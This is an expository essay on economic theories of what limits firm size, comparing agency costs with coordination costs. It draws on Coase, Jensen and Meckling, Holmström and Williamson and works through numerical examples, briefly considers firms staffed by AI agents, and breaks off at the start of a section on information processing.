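# Do agency problems or coordination costs limit the size of firms?

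## What limits the size of a firm

A firm is an organisation that produces goods or services under one direction, with managers assigning people their work instead of leaving them to trade with one another at a price. Firms range from bakeries with four staff to car makers with several hundred thousand, but none has ever grown until it produced everything, and economists have argued for about a century over why. One explanation is that owners, managers and divisions want different things, and the losses from these conflicts mount as the firm grows. The other is that large groups are hard to coordinate even when everyone in them wants the same thing. Both problems lead to the same complaints about big companies, such as slow decisions and misspent money, which is a large part of why people confuse them.

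The limits on firm size need explaining because firms have strong reasons to grow. Many industries have economies of scale, meaning that the cost of each unit falls as output rises. For example, a large manufacturer can buy more specialised machinery and keep it busy all day. The American economist Frank Knight wrote in 1933 that the hope of monopoly profits also gives every firm a strong reason to expand without limit. Knight reasoned that if any competition is to survive, some equally powerful force must make firms less efficient as they grow. Economists call this diseconomies of scale, meaning that the cost of each unit rises with the size of the organisation. Knight doubted that general principles governed the relation between size and efficiency, and attributed much of it to historical accident. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) quoted Knight's passage, disagreed that general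 principles were lacking, and asked, "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?"

### The manager as the bottleneck

British economists were already debating what limits the size of a firm when Coase wrote, because Lancashire cotton and other export industries were in deep trouble after the First World War. A movement for "rationalisation" wanted to merge small firms into large ones, believing that larger firms were more efficient. *Theories of the Firm in England Before Coase* (Cristiano 2015) describes a group of economists in Cambridge and London who resisted that view as a general rule, though the Cambridge members accepted that larger mills would cut costs in Lancashire. The group argued that the cost of machinery per unit might keep falling as output rose, but the cost of management would not. Frederick Lavington argued in 1927 that coordination costs grow with the number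 of different processes a firm takes on, because organising depends on human faculties, which are limited.

Austin Robinson gave the idea its best-known form. His optimum firm is the one with the lowest average cost, given the techniques and organising ability of the day. Its size depends on technique, management, finance, marketing and risk. These forces can favour different sizes, so a plant may be too large to manage well while still too small to make the best use of its machines. Robinson saw no upper limit to technical efficiency, but he wrote that management set "not only a lower but also an upper limit" to the scale of operation.

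Philip Sargant Florence, professor of commerce at Birmingham, disputed this with Robinson in the *Economic Journal* in 1934. He thought of the manager as an organisation, not a person. Managers could specialise just as machinists could, so he saw no size at which returns to scale had to run out. Cristiano calls the exchange rather sterile, which seems harsh, since its central question, whether a team of managers can do more of what one head does, is still open. Arnold Plant, who had taught Coase, sided with Robinson. He wrote that better communications could speed up contacts inside the firm but could not draw an ever greater response from the "still only human" organism trying to direct things from the centre.

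In the same year, Nicholas Kaldor looked for the part of the entrepreneur's work that could limit a firm's growth. He assumed that firms will grow unless something checks them, which Thoburn (1967) later disputed in *The Equilibrium of the Firm*. Kaldor thought neither supervision nor risk-bearing could be the limit, which left coordination, the work of fitting the firm's plans to changing conditions. Coase credits him with stressing, in particular, the likelihood that prices will change. If Kaldor was right, a firm in a world where nothing changed would need little coordination, so the limit on its growth would be weak.

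Much supervision exists because people would otherwise slack, so when Kaldor ruled it out as the limit on firm size, he also set aside much of what later economists would call the agency problem. Robinson's limit, too, is how much a manager can keep in mind, so both men explained why firms stop growing without assuming that employees are disloyal.

### Coase's margin

Robinson and Kaldor had looked inside the firm for a limit on its size. Coase compared the firm with its alternative, the market, and started from the fact that using markets is costly. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Long contracts save some of this trouble, but the buyer cannot say years ahead exactly what he will want done. A firm avoids these costs by replacing many contracts with one. The employee agrees to follow directions, within limits, in return for pay,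 and the employer settles the details later.

In Coase's account, a firm gets larger when it takes in a transaction that the market used to handle. A car maker that starts to make its own seats has grown, even if it sells no more cars. The firm keeps growing until it reaches the Coase margin, where organising one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out on the open market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it. Whether expanding is worthwhile depends only on that next transaction, so a firm that wastes a great deal on its existing business may still gain by expanding, and a very well-run firm may have no reason to.

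The margin exists only if the cost of organising inside rises at some point, and Coase offered three reasons why it might:

1. Each further transaction may cost more to organise than the one before.
2. The entrepreneur may make more mistakes and fail to put people and materials where they are worth most.
3. Some inputs may become dearer, because a small firm has attractions that a large one lacks; some men would sooner head a small business of their own than a department in somebody else's.

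Coase grouped rising organising costs and mistakes under what economists called "diminishing returns to management", and said it was difficult to tell whether these or higher input prices mattered more. He thought both the costs and the mistakes would increase as the firm's transactions spread over more places, became less alike, and became more likely to change in price. Growth tends to add work that is different in kind or further away, which also reduces efficiency.

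Coase also argued that rising costs in one product don't by themselves limit the size of a firm, because the firm can make other products. Earlier economists had concluded that a firm must stop growing where the cost curve for its product turned up. Coase imagined a town with industries arranged in rings around it, and an entrepreneur who starts at one point in one ring. As the entrepreneur expands within that industry, the cost of organising rises until it becomes cheaper to take on a different business nearby than more of the same business further away. The firm then diversifies. A limit on the whole firm therefore has to come from something that all its lines of business share.

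New technology can make firms larger or smaller. The telephone, for example, makes it easier both to run a distant branch, which favours larger firms, and to deal with a distant supplier, which favours smaller ones. Coase concluded that the effect on size depends on whether the cost of organising work within the firm or the cost of using the market falls further, and his argument gives no way to tell in advance which will.

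The marginal condition does not specify what "the costs of organising" include. The phrase could cover the cost of paying a foreman to watch for idlers, the losses when a head office reads reports too slowly, or both. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) class Robinson and Coase as writers on coordination frictions. They list transaction costs, limits on maintaining capabilities, property rights, information costs and agency problems as later additions, and note that these overlap. Comparing agency problems with coordination costs requires a rule for assigning a given loss to one or the other.

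### Sorting the losses

Value matching is the hypothetical condition in which all parts of an organisation, including its owners, rank outcomes in the same way. Losses that would vanish under value matching are agency costs. They arise because the person or unit acting has different goals from the one it acts for, and they include what the firm spends on monitoring and incentives to keep that difference in check. Losses that would remain are coordination costs, which come from delay, misunderstanding, limited attention and clashing plans.

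Many writers use "coordination costs" more broadly than this. The interwar economists Cristiano discusses meant more or less all the costs of managing a firm, so not every mention of the phrase in that literature is evidence against the agency explanation.

Shirking is easy to classify as an agency problem. If a clerk who reads the newspaper when the supervisor is out cared about the firm's results as much as the owner does, he would work instead, and the firm would not need the supervisor's rounds. The lost hours and the rounds are both agency costs. A padded divisional budget is usually an agency cost too. A division head who needs 10 million asks for 12 because she enjoys the slack; if she shared the firm's goals, she would ask for 10. But she may have added the 2 million because nobody can predict what next year's materials will cost. A head who fully shared the firm's goals would do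 the same and explain why, and if the money then sits idle, the loss comes from uncertainty.

A misunderstood order is a coordination cost. Suppose head office asks for "the blue valves", meaning the ones in the blue catalogue, and the plant paints its valves blue. The order has gone wrong even though everybody wanted the right valves. Such misunderstandings can accumulate as instructions pass through several layers of managers, and they are one source of the "control loss" in models of hierarchy such as the one in Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). A late report is normally a coordination cost too, if the analyst had six others to write or the report sat on a director's desk for a week. It is an agency cost if the analyst held it back until after the bonus round because it contained bad news.

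Information withheld out of rivalry is the agency cost most likely to be mistaken for a coordination cost. Suppose a company's northern sales team learns that a big customer is about to switch suppliers but does not tell the southern team, because the two are competing for the same promotion. This is an agency cost because the northern team would have passed on the news if the teams had shared goals. An outsider might see a communication failure and recommend a shared database, but the northern team would not enter the information. Counting delays or missing messages therefore measures neither cost unless we also know why they happened.

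The test does not classify every cost clearly. Coase describes a manager who wants extra pay to give up his independence and join a large firm. If he cared only about the firm's results, he would accept less, so under the test the premium is an agency cost. But he neither shirks nor deceives anyone, and the cost would remain if the shared goals included his own contentment. It is better to treat this premium separately than to count it as either an agency cost or a coordination cost.

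Agreement within a firm does not guarantee owner alignment, the condition in which the organisation's parts want what its owners want. Suppose a company's managers and staff all want it to be as big as possible, while its shareholders want profit. The parts have value matching among themselves, and nobody hides anything from a colleague, but the shareholders still lose money. The agreement may even make the staff better at getting their way.

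Hadfield and Koh give a recent reason to distinguish agency problems from coordination costs. They suggest that the obstacles to unlimited growth may be peculiar to humans, such as slow communication and most people's dislike of work. Value matching would stop dislike of work from causing shirking, but it would not speed up communication. A firm staffed by artificial agents might overcome only one of these obstacles, and whether it could then grow larger would depend on which one had been limiting its size.

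### What it means for one cost to dominate

The claim that agency costs "dominate" coordination costs, or the reverse, could mean that the dominant costs are larger in total, that they rise faster as the firm grows, or that removing them would change the firm's size more. A small invented example is enough to distinguish these three meanings.

Suppose that each unit of activity a firm brings inside gains it 10 compared with leaving that unit to the market. Coordination costs 6 per unit, whatever the firm's size. The agency cost of the nth unit is 0.05n, so it is 0.5 for the tenth unit and 5 for the hundredth. The firm grows as long as the next unit brings in more than it costs, and stops where

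10 − 6 − 0.05n = 0, which gives n = 80.

At 80 units, the firm has spent 6 × 80 = 480 on coordination. Its agency costs, treating size as continuous, are 0.025 × 80² = 160, a third as much. Total agency costs would not equal total coordination costs until the firm reached 240 units, far beyond the point where it stops growing, so an auditor who visited it at any stage of its growth would report that coordination was the bigger problem.

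Without coordination costs, the firm would grow until the agency cost of another unit, 0.05n, reached the gain of 10, at 200 units. Without agency costs, it would grow indefinitely, because every further unit would add 10 and cost 6. Agency costs therefore limit the firm's size, even though coordination costs are larger. The coordination cost is the same for every unit and always leaves a net gain, while the agency cost rises with each unit until it cancels that gain.

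This example does not show that agency costs limit real firms. If agency costs were 6 per unit and coordination costs were 0.05n, the conclusion would be reversed. The flat cost also affects size. If the firm halves its coordination cost, it stops at 140 units; if it halves its agency costs instead, it stops at 160. These sizes are close enough that a manager choosing between two modest reforms might reasonably pick the cheaper one. The two costs differ greatly in their effect on size only when one of them is removed entirely.

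The conclusion that the firm would never stop growing without agency costs is also fragile, because even a rise in coordination costs too slight to notice in a small firm would limit its size. If the coordination cost of the nth unit is 6 + 0.01n, it rises a fifth as fast as agency costs. The firm then stops growing at about 67 units with both costs, and at 400 without agency costs.

The same arithmetic applies to Coase's telephone. Suppose it lowers the original coordination cost from 6 to 5, but makes outside suppliers so much easier to use that bringing a unit inside now gains only 8. The firm shrinks from 80 units to 60, even though it is cheaper to run. Any forecast that better communication will produce giant firms therefore has to account for how it changes the cost of using outside suppliers.

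Some of these meanings are easier to measure than others. Adding up the hours lost to meetings gives a total. Comparing small firms with large ones can show how a cost changes with size, if the firms are otherwise alike. Measuring how removing a cost would change a firm's size requires removing it and waiting, which hardly anyone can do in a working company. Value matching is a thought experiment that removes the agency costs and keeps everything else the same.

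In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a 2011 blog post, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that shared values would achieve as much as some people hoped. He was answering Carl Shulman's case for "superorganisms", groups of copied minds that act for shared aims even at the expense of individual members. Hanson allowed that creatures with shared values can coordinate better, "but perhaps not by much", because many other things affect coordination and "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". In the example, perfect value matching removes the 0.05n and leaves the 6. Whether the firm then grows forever or stops at 400 units depends on how much harder, if at all, it gets to coordinate people who already agree as their number rises.

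## Models in which people's goals differ

The invented firm stopped growing at 80 units because the agency cost of adding a unit rose as the firm grew. A small flat cost would not have stopped it. A model of shirking or lobbying therefore explains the limits of firms only if it explains why the loss on the next unit increases with the firm's size. Economists have built several models of conflict inside firms, but few of them explain this.

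### Owners and managers

The standard account of agency costs is Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). It starts from a contract in which a principal engages an agent and delegates some decisions to him. The principal spends money on monitoring, which, as they use the term, includes budget limits and pay schemes as well as inspection. The agent may spend money on bonding, for example by paying for an outside audit to show that he isn't taking the principal's money. Some of the agent's decisions will still differ from those that would be best for the principal, and the residual loss is the money value of that difference. Agency costs are the sum of monitoring spending, bonding spending and the residual loss. Jensen and Meckling apply the term broadly, even to writing their paper together, so it may include some coordination costs too.

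Jensen and Meckling model a founder who runs a firm and at first owns all of it. Every dollar he spends on thicker carpets costs him a dollar. If he sells 5% of the shares, each dollar of carpet costs him 95 cents and the new shareholders pay the rest, so he buys more. Jensen and Meckling thought the main conflict was probably that a manager with a smaller stake has less reason to go to the trouble of finding new ventures or learning new technologies.

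Investors foresee this and pay less for the shares, which means that the founder bears the whole expected loss himself. He therefore has good reason to agree to audits and other controls whenever they save more than they cost. He also has a reason to keep the firm small. Once his own money runs out, he can expand only by selling more shares, and each sale reduces his stake. Without monitoring, he stops where

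ΔV − ΔI = (1 − α)ΔF.

Here ΔV is the value that the next investment adds before any extra perks, ΔI is its cost, α is the founder's remaining stake and ΔF is the extra money he spends on perks. At the margin he values a dollar of perks at only α dollars, so the rest is wasted. Suppose an investment costs 10 million and adds 10.3 million in value. Paying for it with new shares would leave him with 60% of the firm and lead him to spend another 1 million on perks. The waste of 400,000 exceeds the gain of 300,000, so he turns the investment down, though he would have made it with his own money. The firm usually ends up smaller than it would be without agency costs. Jensen and Meckling allow exceptions, such as when projects are so profitable that the founder takes them all.

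The agency cost in this model rises because the founder runs short of money. Firm size matters only indirectly, since a billionaire could own a large company outright without incurring the cost. The cost also has a ceiling. A manager with 1% of the shares already ignores 99% of the price of the carpet, and doubling the size of the company can hardly increase that share. The model therefore explains why a family firm might hesitate before its first share issue much better than why a company with a million shareholders stops growing. Jensen and Meckling admitted that they had not worked out how their analysis applies to very large corporations whose managers own little stock. They did suggest that total agency costs are higher in larger firms because monitoring is harder, but the total can rise while the cost per unit stays flat.

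Larger ownership stakes and pay tied to the share price both bring the manager's interests closer to the shareholders'. Product competition does less than many economists had claimed, because wasteful managers do not endanger a firm if all its rivals' managers are equally wasteful. Competition for the manager's job helps more, and so does the possibility that someone who could run the company better will buy it. *The Structure of Ownership* argues that firms consider more than the danger of shirking when they settle on an ownership structure, so widely dispersed shares do not necessarily mean that shirking has been neglected.

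### Sharing a team's output

The founder bears the full cost of his effort but collects only part of the result. In 1982, the economist Bengt Holmström studied the same problem in teams where everyone can see the total output but not who contributed what. In a simple version with n members, member i puts in effort eᵢ at a personal cost of eᵢ²/2, and the team's output is the sum of all the efforts.

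One more unit of effort adds 1 to output and costs the member eᵢ, so the best level for the team is eᵢ = 1. Each member then produces 1 at a cost of 1/2, a net gain of 1/2. But if the members share the output equally, each of them chooses effort to maximise

(e₁ + … + eₙ)/n − eᵢ²/2.

An extra unit of effort now earns each member only 1/n, so each chooses eᵢ = 1/n. In a team of ten, everyone works a tenth as hard as they should. Total output is n × 1/n = 1 whatever the size of the team, so a hundred people sharing equally produce as much as one person working alone.

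The loss per member, compared with efficient effort, is ½(1 − 1/n)², which is 0.125 for a pair, 0.405 for a team of ten and 0.490 for a team of a hundred. The loss rises with size, but most of it is already present in a team of ten. If working together multiplies what each unit of effort produces by k, partners do better than they would alone only when k² exceeds n²/(2n − 1). Teamwork would have to make each unit of effort about 2.3 times as productive for ten partners, and about 7 times as productive for a hundred.

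Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, writes out Holmström's proof that no sharing rule, however unequal or complicated, can produce efficient effort if the members always divide exactly what they make. Nobody knows who slacked, so a fall in output has to reduce every member's pay by enough to deter him. Near the efficient level, a member who lets output fall by 1 saves about 1 in effort. Deterring all n members would therefore take pay cuts of about n in total, but total pay falls by only 1 when output does.

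An outside owner who holds the money can solve this problem. Suppose the owner promises each of ten members 0.8 if output reaches 10, and nothing if it falls short. Working costs a member 0.5, so he gains 0.3 if he works and gets nothing if he slacks. Everyone works, and the owner keeps 2. The same bonus works for a thousand people with a target of 1,000, so in theory the agency cost disappears whatever the firm's size.

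However, a member who expects the others to slack cannot reach the target alone, so he slacks too. The lecture notes *moral hazard* list this among the problems of such contracts. The problem would disappear under value matching, even though it looks like a failure of coordination, because each member's effort adds more than it costs whatever the others do. The owner also has a conflict of interest. If one of the ten members does nothing, output is 9, nobody earns the bonus, and the owner keeps 9 instead of 2, so he could profit by bribing a single member to stay idle. With a thousand members he would gain 799, and the bribe would still need to be only a little over 0.3.

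Bad luck is probably a bigger difficulty in practice, since output can fall short even when everyone has worked. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that Holmström's remedy does not generally work when members dislike risk. He described an alternative, the "massacre" contract, which few firms have probably tried. It punishes all but one member when output is low, and can sometimes bring about efficient effort while still paying out exactly what the team makes.

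Luck also gives small teams an advantage. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, found that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the employer sees only their joint output, and reported that American survey data fitted this result. This may be because the employer is unlikely to notice one idler in a large team. If each person's output varies at random by about 1, the total varies by about 2 in a team of four and by about 10 in a team of a hundred, while one idler lowers the total by 1 in either team.

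This is a reason for agency costs to rise with size, but the relevant size is that of the group whose work the employer can measure only as a whole. A firm of 10,000 people may consist of a thousand teams whose results can be measured separately. The firm can also compare teams that face the same luck, such as two shops on the same street, to remove some of the noise in their results. Holmström (1981), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concluded that competition among employees is useful only for the information it extracts.

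### Supervising the supervisors

A firm that cannot infer effort from output can pay someone to supervise the workers, but the supervisor may shirk too. Williamson's 1967 model of hierarchy assumed that some control is lost at each layer. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, tried to derive this loss from shirking and found that it need not limit the firm's size. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, sets out their argument.

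In one model, supervisors and workers dislike work equally. A supervisor divides his time evenly among his subordinates and finds out how long some of them worked. Those people are paid for those hours, and the rest get the full wage. The more subordinates he has, the less likely each is to be checked, and the less each works. An owner who does all the supervising herself therefore soon stops hiring.

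She can expand the firm further by hiring supervisors and checking on them as she used to check on the workers. Suppose one person can keep ten others working properly, each production worker brings in 100, and everyone's wages average 80. These figures are invented, but the example follows the logic of the proof.

| Production workers | Supervisors below the owner | Profit | Profit per production worker |
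|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 200 | 20.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,200 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 11,200 | 11.2 |
| 10,000 | 1,110 | 111,200 | 11.1 |

In a very large firm, supervisors cost nearly 9 per production worker, and this figure hardly changes as the firm grows, so total profit grows without limit. This holds only if the owner earns more by supervising one group than by doing production work herself. If the average wage were 92, she would make only 80 from her first ten workers, and a firm of a hundred workers would lose 120.

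The result also requires that employees not know when the checks will come. If they do know, they work only while somebody is watching. Getting ten workers to put in half a week each would then take five weeks of supervision every week. The supervisors also work only while watched, so those five weeks require another five from the layer above, and so on up to the owner, who has only one week to give. This limits the firm's size. But Mookherjee notes that even some scope for surprise checks removes the limit, because one supervisor can then keep more than one person at work. Employers can usually arrange surprise checks, so the unlimited case seems more realistic.

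Calvo and Wellisz also assume that supervisors report honestly. Jean Tirole pointed out in 1986 that a worker might pay his supervisor to hide evidence that the job was easy. The firm can reward supervisors for handing over such evidence and shrink the bonuses that make hiding it worthwhile, but supervisors who dislike risk then want higher pay, and workers with smaller bonuses do less. Whether such collusion limits the firm's size depends on how the firm expands. Mookherjee describes an example by Datta in which collusion limits size because the chance of contradictory audit reports, which deters collusion, falls as the firm grows. In a model by Tsumagari, collusion sets no limit because supervisors with overlapping territories check one another and the firm can expand within existing layers instead of adding new ones.

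Qian did obtain a limit on firm size in 1994 by assuming that the efforts of successive layers multiply together. If everyone works at 90% of full effort, five layers produce 59% of the possible output and ten produce 35%. Mookherjee objects that Qian never explains why a supervisor's idleness should reduce output beyond its effect on the people he supervises. It might if supervisors also made decisions and passed on information, but the model leaves those jobs out. Mookherjee concludes that the puzzle remains unsolved.

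### What subordinates know

Employees can hide information as well as shirk. A plant manager who knows that a job will cost 6 may say that it will cost 8 and keep the difference, which economists call an information rent. McAfee and McMillan (1995), in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, argued that such private information makes a hierarchy costly to run, and that the cost rises with the distance between the person who has the information and the person who decides. In an earlier version with the same title (McAfee and McMillan 1990), the boss recovers some of the rent by paying subordinates less than the full value of what they add, and the firm produces inefficiently as a result.

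A much simpler example than theirs shows how layers make this worse. Suppose a job is worth 1 to the owner, and its cost, which only the worker knows, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so the job is always worth doing. If the owner offers a price p, the worker accepts with probability p, and the owner's expected profit is p(1 − p). The owner does best by offering 1/2, so half of the jobs go undone. Now suppose a manager between them receives q for each finished job and keeps whatever he does not pay the worker. By the same reasoning, he offers the worker q/2, and the owner again does best by setting q at 1/2. The worker is then offered 1/4, so three-quarters of the jobs go undone. Each further layer halves the number of finished jobs again.

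The agency cost per job rises only slowly with size here, because a firm adds few layers as it grows. If everyone can deal with ten subordinates, a firm can handle 10 jobs without middle managers, 100 with one layer of them and 1,000 with two. The owner's expected profit per job falls from 1/4 to 1/8 to 1/16, but total expected profit rises from 2.5 to 12.5 to 62.5, so an owner with no rivals would keep expanding. But ten separate owners, each dealing directly with ten workers, would make a total of 25 from 100 jobs, twice what a single owner would make from them.

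Competition therefore matters more here than in Jensen and Meckling's model, where agency problems may hurt all rivals equally. McAfee and McMillan concluded that a firm with a long hierarchy may not be viable in a competitive industry, because it needs rents to function and competition may eliminate them.

Better contracts could in principle remove the effect of the layers. Mookherjee explains that an owner who deals with everyone directly always does at least as well as one who delegates, provided that communication costs nothing, the owner can commit to a complete contract, and employees do not collude. If the owner in the example did this, half of the jobs would go undone, however many workers there were. The share lost rises with size only because one person cannot deal with 1,000 workers. The rents are agency costs, but they multiply because of this limit on attention, which is a coordination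 cost that value matching would not remove.

### Lobbying headquarters

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts use the term "influence costs" for the losses that arise when people inside an organisation try to sway its decisions for their own benefit. For example, a division head may spend time polishing forecasts for the budget round instead of running her division. Influence costs include her wasted time, any bad decisions headquarters makes because it believes her, and the rules the firm adopts to protect itself. None of this would happen under value matching, because she would have no reason to want a larger budget than headquarters wanted her to have.

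The cost of lobbying per division need not keep rising as a company adds divisions. Suppose that headquarters has a pot containing 1 million for each of its k divisions, and that a division's chance of winning the whole pot equals its share of the total spent on lobbying. In equilibrium, each division spends (k − 1)/k million, which is 500,000 with two divisions, 900,000 with ten and 990,000 with a hundred. Lobbying wastes money at every size, but beyond about ten divisions the waste per division is nearly constant. For lobbying to halt growth, larger headquarters would have to control more discretionary money per division, or lobbying would have to distort their decisions more. Either may happen, but neither follows from the existence of influence costs alone.

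A firm can discourage lobbying by limiting what people can gain from it. It might allocate budgets by a fixed formula, promote by seniority or refuse to reopen decisions. These rules also shut out honest information, so a division that has found an excellent investment may not get the money for it.

### Why not leave the units alone?

Oliver Williamson's 1985 book *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* poses a puzzle for every explanation of this kind. Suppose that a large firm buys one of its suppliers and lets it carry on as before, intervening only when doing so would bring a gain. With this selective intervention, the two businesses would never do worse together than they did apart, and would occasionally do better, so the firm should keep buying companies. *Diseconomies of Scale* points out that without some limit, industries would concentrate until a single global firm was left,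 which is not happening. Nor are industries splitting into more and more firms as the economy grows, as they would if each had a fixed best size of firm.

Williamson answered that headquarters cannot make a believable promise to intervene only when it helps. The supplier's boss keeps the profits of his own work until the sale, after which headquarters controls the accounts. It can lower the price at which his unit sells to the rest of the group, charge the unit for head-office overheads or revise his bonus formula after a good year. He expects this, so he works less. He also no longer owns the machines, so a bonus on this year's profit tempts him to overuse them and neglect their maintenance. A court could hardly enforce the promise, because it would have to judge whether each intervention had been worthwhile.

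The effort model from the team problem gives a rough estimate of the value lost to this distrust. An independent boss keeps everything he produces, chooses effort of 1 and creates a net value of 0.5. If he expects headquarters to take a fraction t of what he makes, he chooses 1 − t, and the value falls by t²/2. The loss is 0.02, or 4% of the value, when t is 0.2, and 0.125, or a quarter, when t is 0.5. Mild distrust loses little value, so a few useful interventions would easily make up for it. Williamson's answer is persuasive only where unit managers expect to lose a lot, or where headquarters has little to contribute.

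Concern for reputation would also weaken the argument, since a group that regularly buys companies wants future sellers to trust it. Jensen and Meckling discuss the same incentive for managers who expect to raise money again, and say it increases the benefits of "sainthood". They doubt that it could eliminate agency costs, because careers end and a manager cannot fully guarantee how his successor will behave. Likewise, a chief executive who promises to leave a unit alone cannot fully guarantee that his successor will do so.

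Williamson's answer has a further gap, because it explains why buying a company has a cost but not why a firm would eventually stop buying them. If every unit manager expects to lose a fifth of what he makes, every purchase costs 0.02, and the three-hundredth is as attractive as the first. For growth to stop, either distrust must deepen as the number of units rises or intervention must become less useful. Distrust might deepen because a group with more units has more weak ones for the strong to subsidise. Intervention would become less useful if a headquarters with 300 units to follow noticed problems late and misread the reports, which could happen even if every manager shared headquarters' goals.

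## Models in which everyone wants the same thing

Economists have also built models of firms in which nobody shirks, lies or lobbies, so any loss is a coordination cost. If such a firm still has a largest efficient size, conflict cannot be the only thing that limits firms. Only some of the models have a largest efficient size.

### Teams with a single goal

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out team theory, the economic theory of groups whose members share one goal but hold different information, in their 1972 book *Economic Theory of Teams*. Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may base them on different information. This definition requires slightly more than value matching, because colleagues who want the same thing can still disagree about what will happen. Economists use the theory to work out who should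 know what, who should decide what, and which rule each person should follow.

Suppose an airline has one seat left on a flight and two offices that could sell it. Each office independently has a 50% chance of a customer today. A sale brings in 100, but if both offices sell the seat, the airline pays 400 in compensation and loses 200 overall. If both offices sell to anyone who asks, the airline makes nothing on average. If only one office is allowed to sell, it makes 50. If the offices could check with each other first, they would sell the seat whenever either had a customer, and the airline would make 75. A phone call between them is therefore worth 25. If it costs more than that, the airline's best policy is to have one office turn customers away. The airline then makes 25 less than it could, even though both clerks want the same thing and follow the best available rule, because neither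 knows whether the other has a customer.

A larger team has more people who are ignorant of each other's circumstances, but the resulting loss per person need not grow. Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, studied a team with many production processes. One manager divides a resource among the processes, and each process has its own manager, who makes a local decision. They compared a team in which only the resource manager knows everything with one in which everybody does. If the processes vary independently, the extra communication adds almost nothing to average output per process in a large team. The ups and downs of many independent processes nearly cancel, so each manager can predict the state of the whole without being told. However, in both cases the resource manager has full information about every process, which a big headquarters is supposedly bad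 at gathering.

John Geanakoplos and Paul Milgrom dropped this assumption in 1991 and gave each manager a limited capacity to learn about the shops below. *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) explains why their model still sets no limit on firm size unless the shape of the hierarchy is restricted. Any two firms can merge by making the head of one report to a manager in the other. The new superior may know nothing about the subsidiary, but she can send it resources when her other units need less and otherwise leave it alone, so the merger lowers expected costs without adding managers.

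Williamson argued that headquarters can't credibly promise selective intervention, which means interfering only when it helps. This objection doesn't apply when everyone wants the same thing, because headquarters gains nothing from interfering at other times. Any limit on firm size must then come from headquarters making honest mistakes or costing more than it contributes.

Geanakoplos and Milgrom found a limit on firm size when they assumed that hierarchies are balanced and that managers can learn only about single shops, never about a division's total. The head of a big firm then has to divide money among large divisions after looking at only a handful of their shops. Van Zandt considers this too restrictive because managers in the model cannot add up figures as they pass them up the hierarchy. If managers have the totals and each can read three figures, three managers can allocate resources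 perfectly among seven shops, and 500 managers can do so among 1,001.

### Orders that lose their meaning

In Williamson's 1967 model of hierarchy, a firm has a finite best size because every order comes from the top and loses something at each level. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one chain, eighteen people each copied the previous person's sketch, and an owl turned into a recognisable cat. Williamson thought that reports going up a hierarchy and orders coming down are distorted in the same way. The head of a growing firm also has a fixed amount of attention, so she can learn about its new parts only by knowing less about the old ones.

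Each manager in the model directs s people, which is the span of control, and a fraction α of the superior's intentions survives each step down. If there are m steps between the head and the production workers, the firm has sᵐ production workers, and αᵐ of what the head wants reaches them. When 90% survives each step, 59% remains after five, by the same arithmetic as in Qian's model of effort. Each level of managers earns β times as much as the level below, where β is smaller than s. If a perfectly directed worker adds v after the cost of materials, and earns w, the firm's profit is approximately

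sᵐ × [vαᵐ − ws/(s − β)].

The cost of management per worker levels off, because each new level contains far fewer people than the one below it. The loss of control keeps growing. Treating m as continuous, profit peaks where

αᵐ = (w/v) × s/(s − β) × ln s / ln(αs).

In a hypothetical firm, each manager supervises 10 people, α is 0.9, a perfectly directed worker produces a value of 100, production workers earn 40, and pay doubles at each level up.

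| Steps from the top | Production workers | Intention surviving | Wages per production worker | Profit per production worker | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90.0% | 48.0 | 42.0 | 420 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 72.9% | 49.9 | 23.0 | 22,980 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 59.0% | 50.0 | 9.1 | 905,000 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 53.1% | 50.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 million |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | 47.8% | 50.0 | −2.2 | −21.7 million |

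This firm makes the most money with a million production workers. The most profitable number would be a hundred if only 80% of each order survived, and ten trillion, more than a thousand times the world's population, if 95% did. The model shows how a limit can arise, but whether that limit matters depends almost entirely on α, which is very hard to measure. Profit per worker also falls from the start as the firm grows, so an investor who could employ a million people would do better to set up 100,000 firms of ten, unless size brought some other saving.

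Williamson's α combines coordination costs with agency costs. He wrote that control loss would exist even if subordinates fully shared their superiors' objectives, and that conflicting objectives would add to it. Even with shared objectives, subordinates mishear orders, reports get distorted, and top managers have too little time to attend to everything. When objectives conflict, some people also understand an order but pursue their own aims instead. To separate the two costs, let α = g × c, where g is the fraction of an order that survives garbling and c is the fraction of what people understand that they choose to carry out.

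An α of 0.9 might mean that g is 0.9 and c is 1, so value matching would change nothing. It might also mean that g is 0.95 and c is about 0.947, in which case value matching would raise α to 0.95 and increase the firm in the example from a million workers to ten trillion. Williamson's result fits both cases, so it is not evidence for either explanation until somebody measures g and c separately. Calvo and Wellisz tried to derive the loss from shirking alone, so they were in effect modelling c.

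Multiplying the losses also assumes that nobody corrects them. A plant manager who wants what head office wants, and is told to paint his valves blue, has every reason to call and check the order. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, are pessimistic about such corrections. They let the quality of communication change over time, and conjecture that every hierarchy eventually becomes uncontrollable because a superior with bad enough information can no longer diagnose the problem. They support this with a simulation, which bears more on how long organisations last than on how large they can get.

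### Slow totals and stale news

A report can also arrive intact but too late. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) treated managers as information processors with limited capacity and studied the trade-off between the number of managers and the delay before the firm acts on its information.

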